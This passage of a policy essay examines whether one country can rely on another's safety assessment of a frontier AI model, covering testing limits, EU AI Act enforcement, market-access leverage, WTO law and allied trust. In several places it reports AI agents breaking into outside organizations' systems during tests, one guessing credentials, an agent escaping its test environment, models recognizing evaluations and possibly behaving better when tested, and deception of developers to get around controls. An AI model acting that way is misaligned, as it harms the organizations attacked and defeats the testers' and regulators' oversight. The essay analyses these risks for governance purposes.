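To find two different rules equivalent, the regulator needs to know what level of protection each achieves. In medicine this can be a number, such as the maximum amount of an impurity in a tablet. Two countries can use different methods to measure the impurity and still agree on whether the tablet is under the limit.

The American laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. This specifies how severe the incident must be, but none of the laws sets a maximum probability for it. Developers choose their own thresholds for when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

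Those thresholds are difficult to compare. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards such as ISO 31000. The frameworks often left out why the company had chosen its thresholds and how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. If B's regulator accepts A's law as equivalent, it is therefore accepting the private judgment of each company operating under that law.

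An invented example shows how much depends on that missing step. Suppose a trial finds that novices succeed at a dangerous laboratory task 5% of the time without Kestrel and 10% of the time with it. If 100 people a year attempt the task outside the trial, Kestrel adds about five successes a year. If one person attempts it every ten years, Kestrel adds one success every 200 years. The test result is the same in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of a thousand. Governments hold much of the evidence about how many people would try, and some of it is classified.

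B's regulator could compare procedures instead of outcomes, checking whether A also requires a framework, an assessment and incident reports. This comparison is much easier, and the three American states would pass it immediately. But the finding would be weaker than equivalence in the WTO's sense, which depends on the protection achieved.

### Comparing the evidence

B's regulator would want as full a record for Kestrel as the FDA wanted for each European inspectorate, including the tasks the testers set, the number of attempts they allowed, the transcripts, and the testers' qualifications. Even with that record, it would have trouble using the results because of problems that medicine inspectors rarely face.

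Results depend on how many attempts testers allow and how they prompt and equip the model. Suppose Kestrel completes a difficult hacking task in 2% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably report that it cannot do the task. A tester who allows 100 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of seeing it succeed at least once, and a patient attacker can also try 100 times. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompting and access to a web browser. Most of them raised benchmark scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by as much as a twentyfold increase. When a technique required fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

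Refusals complicate this further. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the July 2026 hacking tests, but testers who receive only the commercial version of a model may record that it can't do a task when it only refused to. Users who get around the refusals will get a different result.

Models also change after testing. The developer may train Kestrel further, loosen a filter, or connect it to new tools without changing its name. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer decides under its own framework when a modification is large enough. Drug makers have less freedom to decide whether a change to their manufacturing process is significant.

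Unlike a factory's filling line, a model may also notice that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a human baseline. The study covered only models of 2025, and recognizing a test doesn't necessarily mean behaving differently in it. But a model that behaves better when it detects a test would make its testers too optimistic, and tests that look artificial would be the easiest to detect.

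Even a flawless test record leaves much uncertainty. If testers run 1,000 independent trials and see no dangerous failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a million uses a day, that would allow up to about 3,000 failures a day. The calculation's least certain assumption is that the trials resemble real use.

Illinois has tried to add an outside check, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes its law as the first to mandate independent audits of this kind. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and compliance with the Act, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This is closer to the FDA's audits of European inspectorates than to a test of the product. Other countries should be able to use the findings fairly easily, because auditors in different countries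 can judge in the same way whether a company followed its written procedures. The audit still wouldn't show whether following those procedures made Kestrel safe.

The auditor's working papers would be harder to share across borders. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate sent to the House, lets a developer require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. State officials receive a redacted copy of the auditor's report. B's regulator could hardly expect to see more than Illinois officials do.

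### What governments learned by testing together

The best available evidence on whether one country can rely on another's safety assessment comes from governments that tried to run the same tests. In November 2024, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya and five other members launched a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member.

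For the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invents facts when it is supposed to answer from a given text. The exercise was a pilot of the method, and its topics were far from catastrophic risk.

Singapore led a larger joint test in early 2025. Participants from nine members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so the same answer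 might count as safe or unsafe depending on who marked it. The participants concluded that such tests need translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for the human reviewers.

If A's testers worked in English and B's population speaks Telugu, B's regulator has a specific reason to repeat part of the assessment. Drug regulators face a comparable problem, because patients in one country might metabolize a drug differently from patients in another, and they have established ways of studying it.

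The third exercise, in mid-2025, covered agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants ran open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. Because agent testing was still so new, their account emphasized problems of method, such as how to set up and interpret the tests, more than the scores.

These exercises were useful and brought regulators' technical staff together, as joint audits did for medicine inspectors. But the inspectors already shared manufacturing standards, while the network's members were still working out what makes a good test. None of the three exercises produced a certificate that one member could accept from another, and only the hacking work dealt with anything close to a catastrophic risk.

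### Deciding: the clauses that already accept another regime's rules

The American state laws contain a small equivalence procedure. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and California treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting duty. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

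New York's version also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it informs the federal authorities. California's does not, so the state might not learn of incidents at companies that choose the federal route.

Illinois extends the idea to its whole Act. Complying with substantially equivalent federal requirements satisfies Illinois law, according to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Senate's text accepted a federal rule only if that rule also required independent audits at least equivalent to the state's.

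These clauses show what a regulator can do today without any advance in the science of testing. An official in Sacramento can compare the deadlines and definitions in two reporting rules without deciding whether a test of Kestrel's ability to design a virus was good enough.

The three clauses let a state accept only federal rules, not those of a foreign country. B's parliament could write a similar clause for A's law, but B would lack one advantage that California has. Federal investigators have power over the companies California regulates, in the same country, whereas the proof that Kestrel's developer had broken A's rule would be in A, held by A's officials.

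B's regulator has good reason to rely more on findings of danger than on findings of safety. If testers in A get Kestrel to break into a well-defended network, B can accept that result with little further work, since they have shown that the model can do it and B can ask to see the transcript. If they don't succeed, the reason might be too few attempts, the wrong tools, or a model that recognized the test. B could therefore agree to act on A's warnings, but treat A's clean results as one piece of evidence and run its own tests on the gravest risks. Medicine regulators can rely on good reports as well as bad ones because their inspections are more mature.

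### Monitoring and withdrawing

If B accepts the assessment, it needs to be told when something goes wrong, and the deadlines for reporting differ. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Illinois shortens this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026), as do California and New York. The EU's Code allows between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm.

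The definitions matter more than the deadlines. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters without authorization, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

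The breach of Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 would probably not have to be reported under California's rules. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and the agent got past a website's restrictions rather than deceiving OpenAI. If Australia had recognized California's reporting rules as equivalent to its own, it might have received no report. The EU's Code is more likely to cover such an event because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches, although regulators would still have to decide how serious this one was.

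Many countries have little capacity of their own to rely on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed the governance of frontier AI in 24 countries, using public information through August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The conference is a Chinese-hosted body, and a review of public documents can miss what governments do in secret, but the weakness it describes is consistent with how slow the Medicare notification was.

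If B disbands its testing team because it relies on A's assessments, it can still stop accepting them, but unlike the FDA, it will have no staff of its own to send instead. Withdrawing acceptance also cannot recall parameters that the developer has already published.

### The case for recognition

Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, makes a broad case for recognition in *The AI Governance Arbitrage*. He warns that developers who find one country's safety tests too burdensome may move their work to a laxer one, and that avoiding safety rules can become a competitive advantage. Start-ups, unlike large companies, also cannot afford lawyers for dozens of regimes. Marwala wants governments to recognize each other's core safety standards and to accept certificates based on technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).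 To gain market access, developers would need "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored their models.

The argument about start-ups is weak for frontier models. The heavier duties in the three American laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company that can train Kestrel can pay for a second assessment.

Mutual recognition can also encourage the arbitrage that Marwala wants to prevent. If B recognizes every regime that has formally adopted a safety framework, a developer can get its assessment from the most lenient one and sell everywhere. Marwala avoids this by also asking for common core standards, but governments would then have to agree on those minimum standards first, which removes much of the usual appeal of mutual recognition.

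His argument is strongest for countries that cannot test models themselves. A government with no evaluators will not get a better assessment by refusing A's, and a competent foreign assessment is better than none. But the government needs some way to tell which foreign assessors are competent. In medicine, the scheme behind the audit indicators helps with this, and a similar body for AI assessors would be worth having even if it never approved a model.

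Marwala cites shipping containers as an example of successful standardization. Anyone can check a container's dimensions with a tape measure. He leaves it to international institutions to develop the measurements for AI and the means of verifying them.

Recognition avoids duplicated work, but it also lowers the chance of finding a dangerous capability. Suppose a competent team has a 60% chance of finding a particular one in Kestrel. If two teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If B accepts A's assessment instead of doing its own, the chance falls to 60%. A second inspection of a well-run tablet factory adds much less, because the first inspector knew what to look for. The benefit of a second assessment shrinks if both teams use the same methods and miss the same things, which is a reason to be careful about standardizing the tests too tightly.

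### What a common standard would have to fix

Ziosi and colleagues see a way to combine the strengths of company safety frameworks and international standards. Company frameworks name specific dangers, set capability thresholds and can change quickly. International standards supply settled vocabulary and systematic procedures that other industries have tried out over decades. But the standards are often abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years, which may be too slow for frontier AI.

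Their recommendations, together with the difficulties that B's regulator met with Kestrel, suggest what a frontier standard would need to contain before one country could rely on another's assessment:

- It would define the dangerous capabilities, explain why each threshold sits where it does, and connect each one to the severity and likelihood of harm.
- It would set a minimum effort for testers, including the number of attempts, the tools they give the model, and access to a version with its refusals removed.
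- It would identify exactly which version and which safeguards the testers examined, and what changes require a new test.
- It would require testers to look for signs that the model recognized the test.
- It would say in advance what a bad result leads to, such as stronger safeguards or no release, and how to judge the risk that remains.
- It would require enough of the record, including failed attempts and uncertainties, for another government's experts to check the conclusion.

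The third and sixth items could be written now, because neither depends on a scientific discovery. A common reporting format would help every regulator that reads a foreign assessment. A minimum effort could also be set now for hacking, where a tester can see whether the attack worked. Experts could keep the detailed tests in an annex and revise it several times a year, while the main text changes more slowly.

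Connecting test results to the likelihood of harm is much further off. For biological weapons, nobody can run the full experiment, and safer substitutes leave room for wide disagreement about what a malicious novice could achieve. For loss of control, researchers do not yet agree on what to measure, and they have no reliable way to prove that a model behaved in a test as it would elsewhere. A standards committee could still vote for a number, and governments could recognize certificates based on it, but B's regulator would be accepting a certificate whose relation to the risk nobody has established.

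## Market access as leverage over foreign developers

A government can attach conditions to the sale of a foreign model, including conditions on the developer's conduct at home. Suppose a developer in country A wants to sell its model, Kestrel, in country B. B could allow the sale only if the developer protects Kestrel's parameters from theft and keeps the agents it is testing in A off the open internet. The threat of exclusion might help prevent a theft or an agent's escape in A if the developer would rather improve its security than lose B's customers, but actually excluding Kestrel from B would not stop either one.

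In the earlier example of ten developers, the total yearly risk fell from 17.8% to about 14.1% when a large country refused the careless developer's model. If the threat of refusal made that developer cut its own risk from 10% to 1%, the total would fall to 9.6%.

### When a developer changes its conduct everywhere

Kestrel's developer can follow B's rule in all its operations, follow it only for customers in B, or leave B. Let V be the yearly profit it would lose by leaving, G the yearly cost of following the rule everywhere, and S the yearly cost of following it only for B, usually with a separate version of the product. A developer that cares only about money leaves if V is the smallest of the three and follows the rule everywhere if G is the smallest. The figures below are invented.

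| Rule and developer | V (profit in B) | G (comply everywhere) | S (comply only for B) | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better security, large sales in B | $1,000 million | $300 million | $500 million | Comply everywhere |
| Three-month delay before each release, large sales in B | $1,000 million | $2,500 million | $400 million | Delay the release only in B |
| Better security, small sales in B | $100 million | $300 million | $500 million | Leave B |

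If the developer delays only the release in B, B's customers get the model three months late, but anyone abroad who wants to attack B gets it immediately.

Some of the rules that matter most to bystanders are hard to apply in only one country. A developer can easily set stricter filters for users in country B, but if customers everywhere use the same model weights, it has to protect every copy, because a thief needs only one. It can, however, sell an older model in B and keep its newest one for customers elsewhere or for internal use, in which case B's conditions would apply to the less dangerous model.

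Small countries have more leverage if they act together. Suppose a developer makes $100 million in profit from each of ten countries, and better security would cost it $300 million. It would leave if only one country required the security, but it would comply if all ten adopted the same rule, because it would then lose $1 billion by leaving. Harmonization matters because ten different rules would cost more to follow than one.

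Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft have already adopted EU privacy policy to keep their European customers, according to Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They call this the clearest example of the "Brussels Effect", the spread of EU rules to companies and governments elsewhere.

### The EU's reach and powers

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2, quoted in Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, 2025). Foreign and EU providers of the most capable models therefore have the same duties to assess and reduce severe risks.

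The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that the office is meant to use in order of severity. It starts by demanding documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said so publicly on 11 September, after questions about OpenAI's agents.

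The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, while one with a turnover of €20 million could face up to €15 million, or three-quarters of its turnover. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a fine can exceed what the company earns in Europe. A developer that makes €1 billion a year in profit there would rather leave than pay €1.5 billion every year, so raising a yearly fine above the developer's European profit adds no leverage.

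Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The office can interview companies' staff during investigations and has opened a channel for whistleblowers. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

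### The first enforcement steps

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

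The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October it confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies it had asked for information, after both had admitted that their models attacked outside organizations during tests. By then Google had disclosed a similar case. One of its Gemini models guessed credentials during a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of three real companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

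Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of the rules. By mid-October the Commission had only requested information and had not found a breach or imposed a sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. It is therefore too early to say whether EU enforcement changes how a foreign developer behaves at home.

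### What the Act leaves out

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them (Article 2(3)). If an army buys a military-only version of Kestrel, the Act does not cover that version, although it still covers the commercial one. The exclusion is understandable, since EU governments did not want Brussels to supervise their armed forces, but it also means the Act's conditions of sale cannot cover a foreign military's AI programme.

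Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

The July intrusion into Hugging Face happened during a test, and some legal experts conclude that the Act did not apply. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

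This reading would let the Commission investigate an escape, but it would do less to prevent one, because the Act would not cover careless containment until the containment failed. The Commission has a stronger legal basis when a developer intends to sell the model in Europe. Pistillo points out that the provider must then assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, including during development.

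A model that its developer never intends to sell is harder to reach through market access. According to Andrš (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in it. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act.

Pistillo examines several readings of Article 2 of the EU AI Act that would cover internal use. A developer "puts into service" an AI system when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. The Act also applies to organizations in the EU that use AI systems, and to foreign providers and users if the system's output is used in the EU. A developer whose engineers in Dublin work with an unreleased model could be covered, but one that uses the model only in California, for work that stays there, probably could not be on these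 grounds. These clauses all concern AI systems, meaning a model together with the software around it. For general-purpose models themselves, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market.

Under recital 97 in the Act's preamble, a developer has no duties for its own model if it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are unaffected. It is unclear whether this exempts a model that writes most of the code for the developer's commercial chatbot. Pistillo concludes that the Act applies to internal use unless the model serves only scientific research and development, but calls the question open.

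The remaining uncertainty matters because pressure on sales can lead a developer to keep a model for internal use. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch. A developer could follow that advice and still run the system internally, where it is most doubtful that the Act applies.

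A law could be triggered by harm instead of sale. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, reported on an expert meeting in Oxford that suggested covering any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Such a clause would apply to an escaped AI agent even if its developer had sold nothing in Britain. Enforcing it would still be difficult if the company had no customers, staff or assets in Britain to lose.

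### Certifying states instead of companies

The EU has to supervise each foreign developer itself. Trager and colleagues would give that job to the developer's home government and use trade to make sure the government does it. The scheme has five steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian frontier AI, and each sets up a regulator to apply them.
2. They create an International AI Organization (IAIO), which develops the standards further and audits states. It checks whether a state has put the standards into law and is able to enforce them.
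3. The IAIO certifies the states that pass. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Member states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting specialized chips and other AI inputs to those states.
5. In a stronger version, a state must adopt these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate.

The IAIO's standards might require states to license developers, data centres with more than about 1,000 specialized chips, and models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the EU's current threshold. A developer would have to give its regulator information before training began. The rules would therefore cover models that never go on sale, which the AI Act may not do.

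Certifying states also protects commercial secrets, because each national regulator inspects its own country's companies and the IAIO inspects the regulator. The FDA similarly assessed European drug inspectorates instead of the drugs themselves. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly.

States often prefer to leave trade sanctions to others, because a state that stops trading with a rule-breaker loses business. The fifth step is meant to solve this problem. Under the stronger version, a state that kept trading with a rule-breaker would lose its own certificate and its free access to the other members' markets. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also used trade measures against outsiders. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could unravel if one of a few large markets left.

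A ban on importing goods designed with uncertified AI would put far more money at stake than a ban on foreign AI services. Suppose an uncertified country's AI company earns $100 million abroad, while the country exports $200 billion of cars, medicines and other goods. Under the import ban, exporters with no previous interest in AI safety would put pressure on their government.

A ban on importing goods made with AI from uncertified countries would also be very hard to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell from looking at a car which model its engineers used. Forestry certifiers track timber through every company that handles it, and Trager and colleagues discuss similar tracking for digital goods. But a car has thousands of parts, and an engineer can consult a model without leaving any trace in the part. Member states would probably have to rely on company declarations, or ban whole categories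 of goods from uncertified countries and accept the disruption.

The scheme, proposed in 2023, leaves out AI that states build for military and intelligence purposes, on the expectation that the serious risks would appear first in civilian AI and that military limits would take longer to agree on.

### What aviation and finance show

Aviation and finance regulators already audit states in this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if its supervision falls short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, checks whether governments enforce those rules and puts weak performers on a "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations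 in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This suggests that listing gets governments to comply, but it is weaker evidence that listing reduces laundering, which is hard to measure. Yearly civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, although better aircraft must explain much of the improvement.

Other countries can use these audits as leverage because they control something the audited country needs. An airline has to land at their airports, and launderers often want to move money through their banks. Banning a badly supervised airline prevents it from crashing in their territory, but an AI agent that escapes from a banned developer can still reach their computers. The great powers also had similar interests in safe aviation, and Trager and colleagues expect their interests in AI to diverge more.

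### A US standards body for models of any origin

The United States could set conditions for entry to its own market. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would eventually do so. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organization that polices American brokers under government supervision.

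The body would set benchmarks and thresholds, and any model that met them would count as frontier-class. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk areas, along with signs of deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis says the framework could apply to models from any country, whether or not their parameters are public. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

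Benchmarks have an advantage over counting training operations because they would bring small but very capable models under review. The body would need to keep some tests secret, or developers could train their models to pass them. Hassabis proposes that it consult developers on the tests at first and write its own later. He runs one of the companies it would test, and industry would supply most of its money, so its independence would depend heavily on writing its own tests and on federal supervision.

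The proposal would require developers to pass the tests before deployment in the US market, but not before internal use. It would also encourage them to improve their internal security and vet key staff.

Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of 2026 and said he was hearing "very positive" noises from the administration, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan on the same template, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Foreign reactions may matter more to the body's reach. China had called for a global AI organization open to all countries. Hassabis offered foreign companies only one incentive, access to the US market, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questioned why they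 would submit to American approval.

### Where the leverage runs out

A developer that earns little in a foreign market has little reason to keep access to it. One that relies on domestic customers is like the seller with small sales in B, which leaves the market rather than spend $300 million on security. A state-backed project may not need revenue at all. Its government funds the model for military strength, prestige or independence from foreign suppliers, and a foreign ban may strengthen the case for independence.

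Threatening to withdraw market access may have little effect on developers of open-weight models, who may earn nothing from downloads. The AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so their developers have the full duties, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). But a developer with no revenue from a market would lose little by being excluded from it. A regulator could stop local cloud companies from offering the model, but this would inconvenience ordinary customers more than an attacker who already has a copy. The Oxford meeting suggested rewarding these developers instead, with free evaluations and safety certificates. That might attract a developer that wants businesses to trust its model, and it would cost a government little to try.

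Even a developer with large foreign sales may defy a government's threat to shut it out of the market, because it knows how hard it is for a country that depends on its model to give that model up. If the developer leaves, the country loses the product and the reports the developer had to send its regulator. The developer also no longer has a commercial reason to keep the extra security it installed for that market, so the risks of model theft and escape may rise.

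The developer's home government can also retaliate. President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If B sells €500 billion of goods a year to A, one extra percentage point of tariffs costs €5 billion, more than three times the €1.5 billion fine in the earlier example. B's car makers and farmers would then have a strong interest in lenient AI regulation. This is probably the most serious limit on the EU's leverage over American developers, because the US government can threaten companies that have nothing to do with AI.

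### Conditions on market access under WTO law

The home government could instead challenge the conditions at the WTO. How far trade law covers AI is debatable, and a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service. Trager and colleagues argue that even if trade law applies, it allows their scheme. The WTO's agreements on goods and on services both permit measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as the measures do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a restriction on trade.

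To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO panels have considered how important its purpose is, how much it contributes to that purpose, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Preventing a catastrophe is clearly important. It is harder to show that the measure contributes to that purpose, because B would have to argue that the threat of a ban improves the developer's security in A. A could also argue that accepting its own assessment was a less restrictive alternative. B's conditions would concern how the developer works rather than the product it delivers, and Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions "arguably" cover such rules.

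The agreements also contain security exceptions. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take any action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The services agreement has a matching clause. Governments long disagreed about whether anyone else could review such a decision.

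In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods bound by road and rail for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that it alone could judge its security needs. But the WTO panel held that it could check objectively whether an emergency existed, meaning armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences were not enough by themselves. A state may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must be a plausible way to protect them. Russia won under this test because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly met the definition of an emergency.

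Under this ruling, a state could probably ban a rival's models during a military crisis. The EU would find it much harder to justify a peacetime ban on an American model over lax security at the developer's laboratory, and would do better to rely on the exceptions for life and health. Trade law may deter governments less than tariffs do. The WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, and since then governments that lost before a panel have been able to stall the ruling by appealing.

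### Developers that sell worldwide

Defenders of market access can reply that the developers who matter most today all want foreign customers. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen in October named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the organizations whose agents had caused incidents. All four sell to Europeans or earn money from them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Training a frontier model costs so much that a private company can hardly afford to give up the European market, and investors would notice if it did.

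This is a good answer to the worry about developers with little foreign revenue, at least for now. A company that sells worldwide has a reason to accept conditions that cost little compared with its foreign profits, such as better security, outside tests and faster incident reports. These conditions would have helped in 2026. If the EU and Australia had both made prompt notification a condition of sale, OpenAI would have risked losing access to both markets by taking twelve weeks to report the Medicare breach.

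The reply is weaker for conditions that would slow a developer down. Some developers expect their models to do much of the research on the models that follow, and Pistillo cites one that aimed for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a foreign country demanded limits on this internal research, the developer would compare its profits there with the value of staying ahead of rivals. If those profits were $1 billion and it valued its lead at $5 billion, it would give up the market. Its home government could still impose the limits, because a developer cannot leave its home country as easily as it can stop selling in a foreign one.

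## Trust and secrecy among allies

A government whose market is too small to sway a foreign developer can still hope that the developer's home government will restrain the company. Suppose countries A and B are close allies and Kestrel's developer is based in A. B's regulator would like to rely on A's officials, who have tested Kestrel and have legal power over the company at every stage of the model's life. This should be easier between allies, who already exchange intelligence and do not expect to attack one another. But A is least free to share the findings B most needs, which concern weapons and hacking.

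### What B has to believe about A

A regulator that accepts a foreign assessment gives up some of its authority. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2016), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe mutual recognition as a transfer of authority from the host country, where the product is sold, to the home country, where it comes from, "subject to agreed (and managed) conditions". Kalypso Nicolaidis, a political scientist, calls this managed mutual recognition, because governments seldom hand over authority completely. They recognize only some products or rules. The host regulator keeps some powers, the two sides monitor each other, and a partner has to meet conditions before recognition starts and keep meeting them afterwards. The US-EU arrangement on medicines fits this description closely.

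Before accepting A's verdict on Kestrel, B's regulator would need to believe that A's testers are competent, independent of A's developers, candid about bad results, and quick to warn of changes.

Competence is the easiest of these to check. B can send people to watch the testers at work, as the FDA watched European audits, or give them a problem whose answer it already knows. For instance, B could train small models to hide harmless skills, such as translating an invented language, unless the user types a password. If A's laboratory uncovers 18 of 20 hidden skills, B learns a good deal about the laboratory's competence without either side revealing anything about weapons.

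Independence is harder to establish. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the American government, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business. The commerce secretary has designated it as industry's point of contact for this testing, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This does not show that CAISI is lenient, but its agreements with developers are voluntary, so a company that disliked its findings could stop handing over models. The medicine regulators checked for conflicts of interest with a signed questionnaire, which would not reveal a government's wish to see its leading AI company win.

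Candor depends on people above the testers. A skilled and honest laboratory may still work for a government that decides what allies hear.

B also needs to be told quickly if the developer alters Kestrel, the testers find a mistake in their earlier work, or A changes its policy. Policy can change fast even between allies, as when a US order in June 2026 cut off users in allied countries too.

This kind of trust comes partly from working under common rules. Davies, in *Trust and Mutual Recognition in the Services Directive*, a study of EU law, argues that mutual recognition requires trust in advance, while harmonized legislation tends to create it. If he is right, A and B might do better to agree on a few common rules first and recognize each other's assessments later. Chase and Pelkmans (2015), in *This time it's different*, a study of a proposed US-EU trade agreement, argue that cooperation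 between regulators depends on each seeing that the other can help it do its own job better. An AI regulator with few testers would see that immediately, but a government with many testers has less to gain from cooperating and more secrets that could leak.

### What allied institutes have agreed

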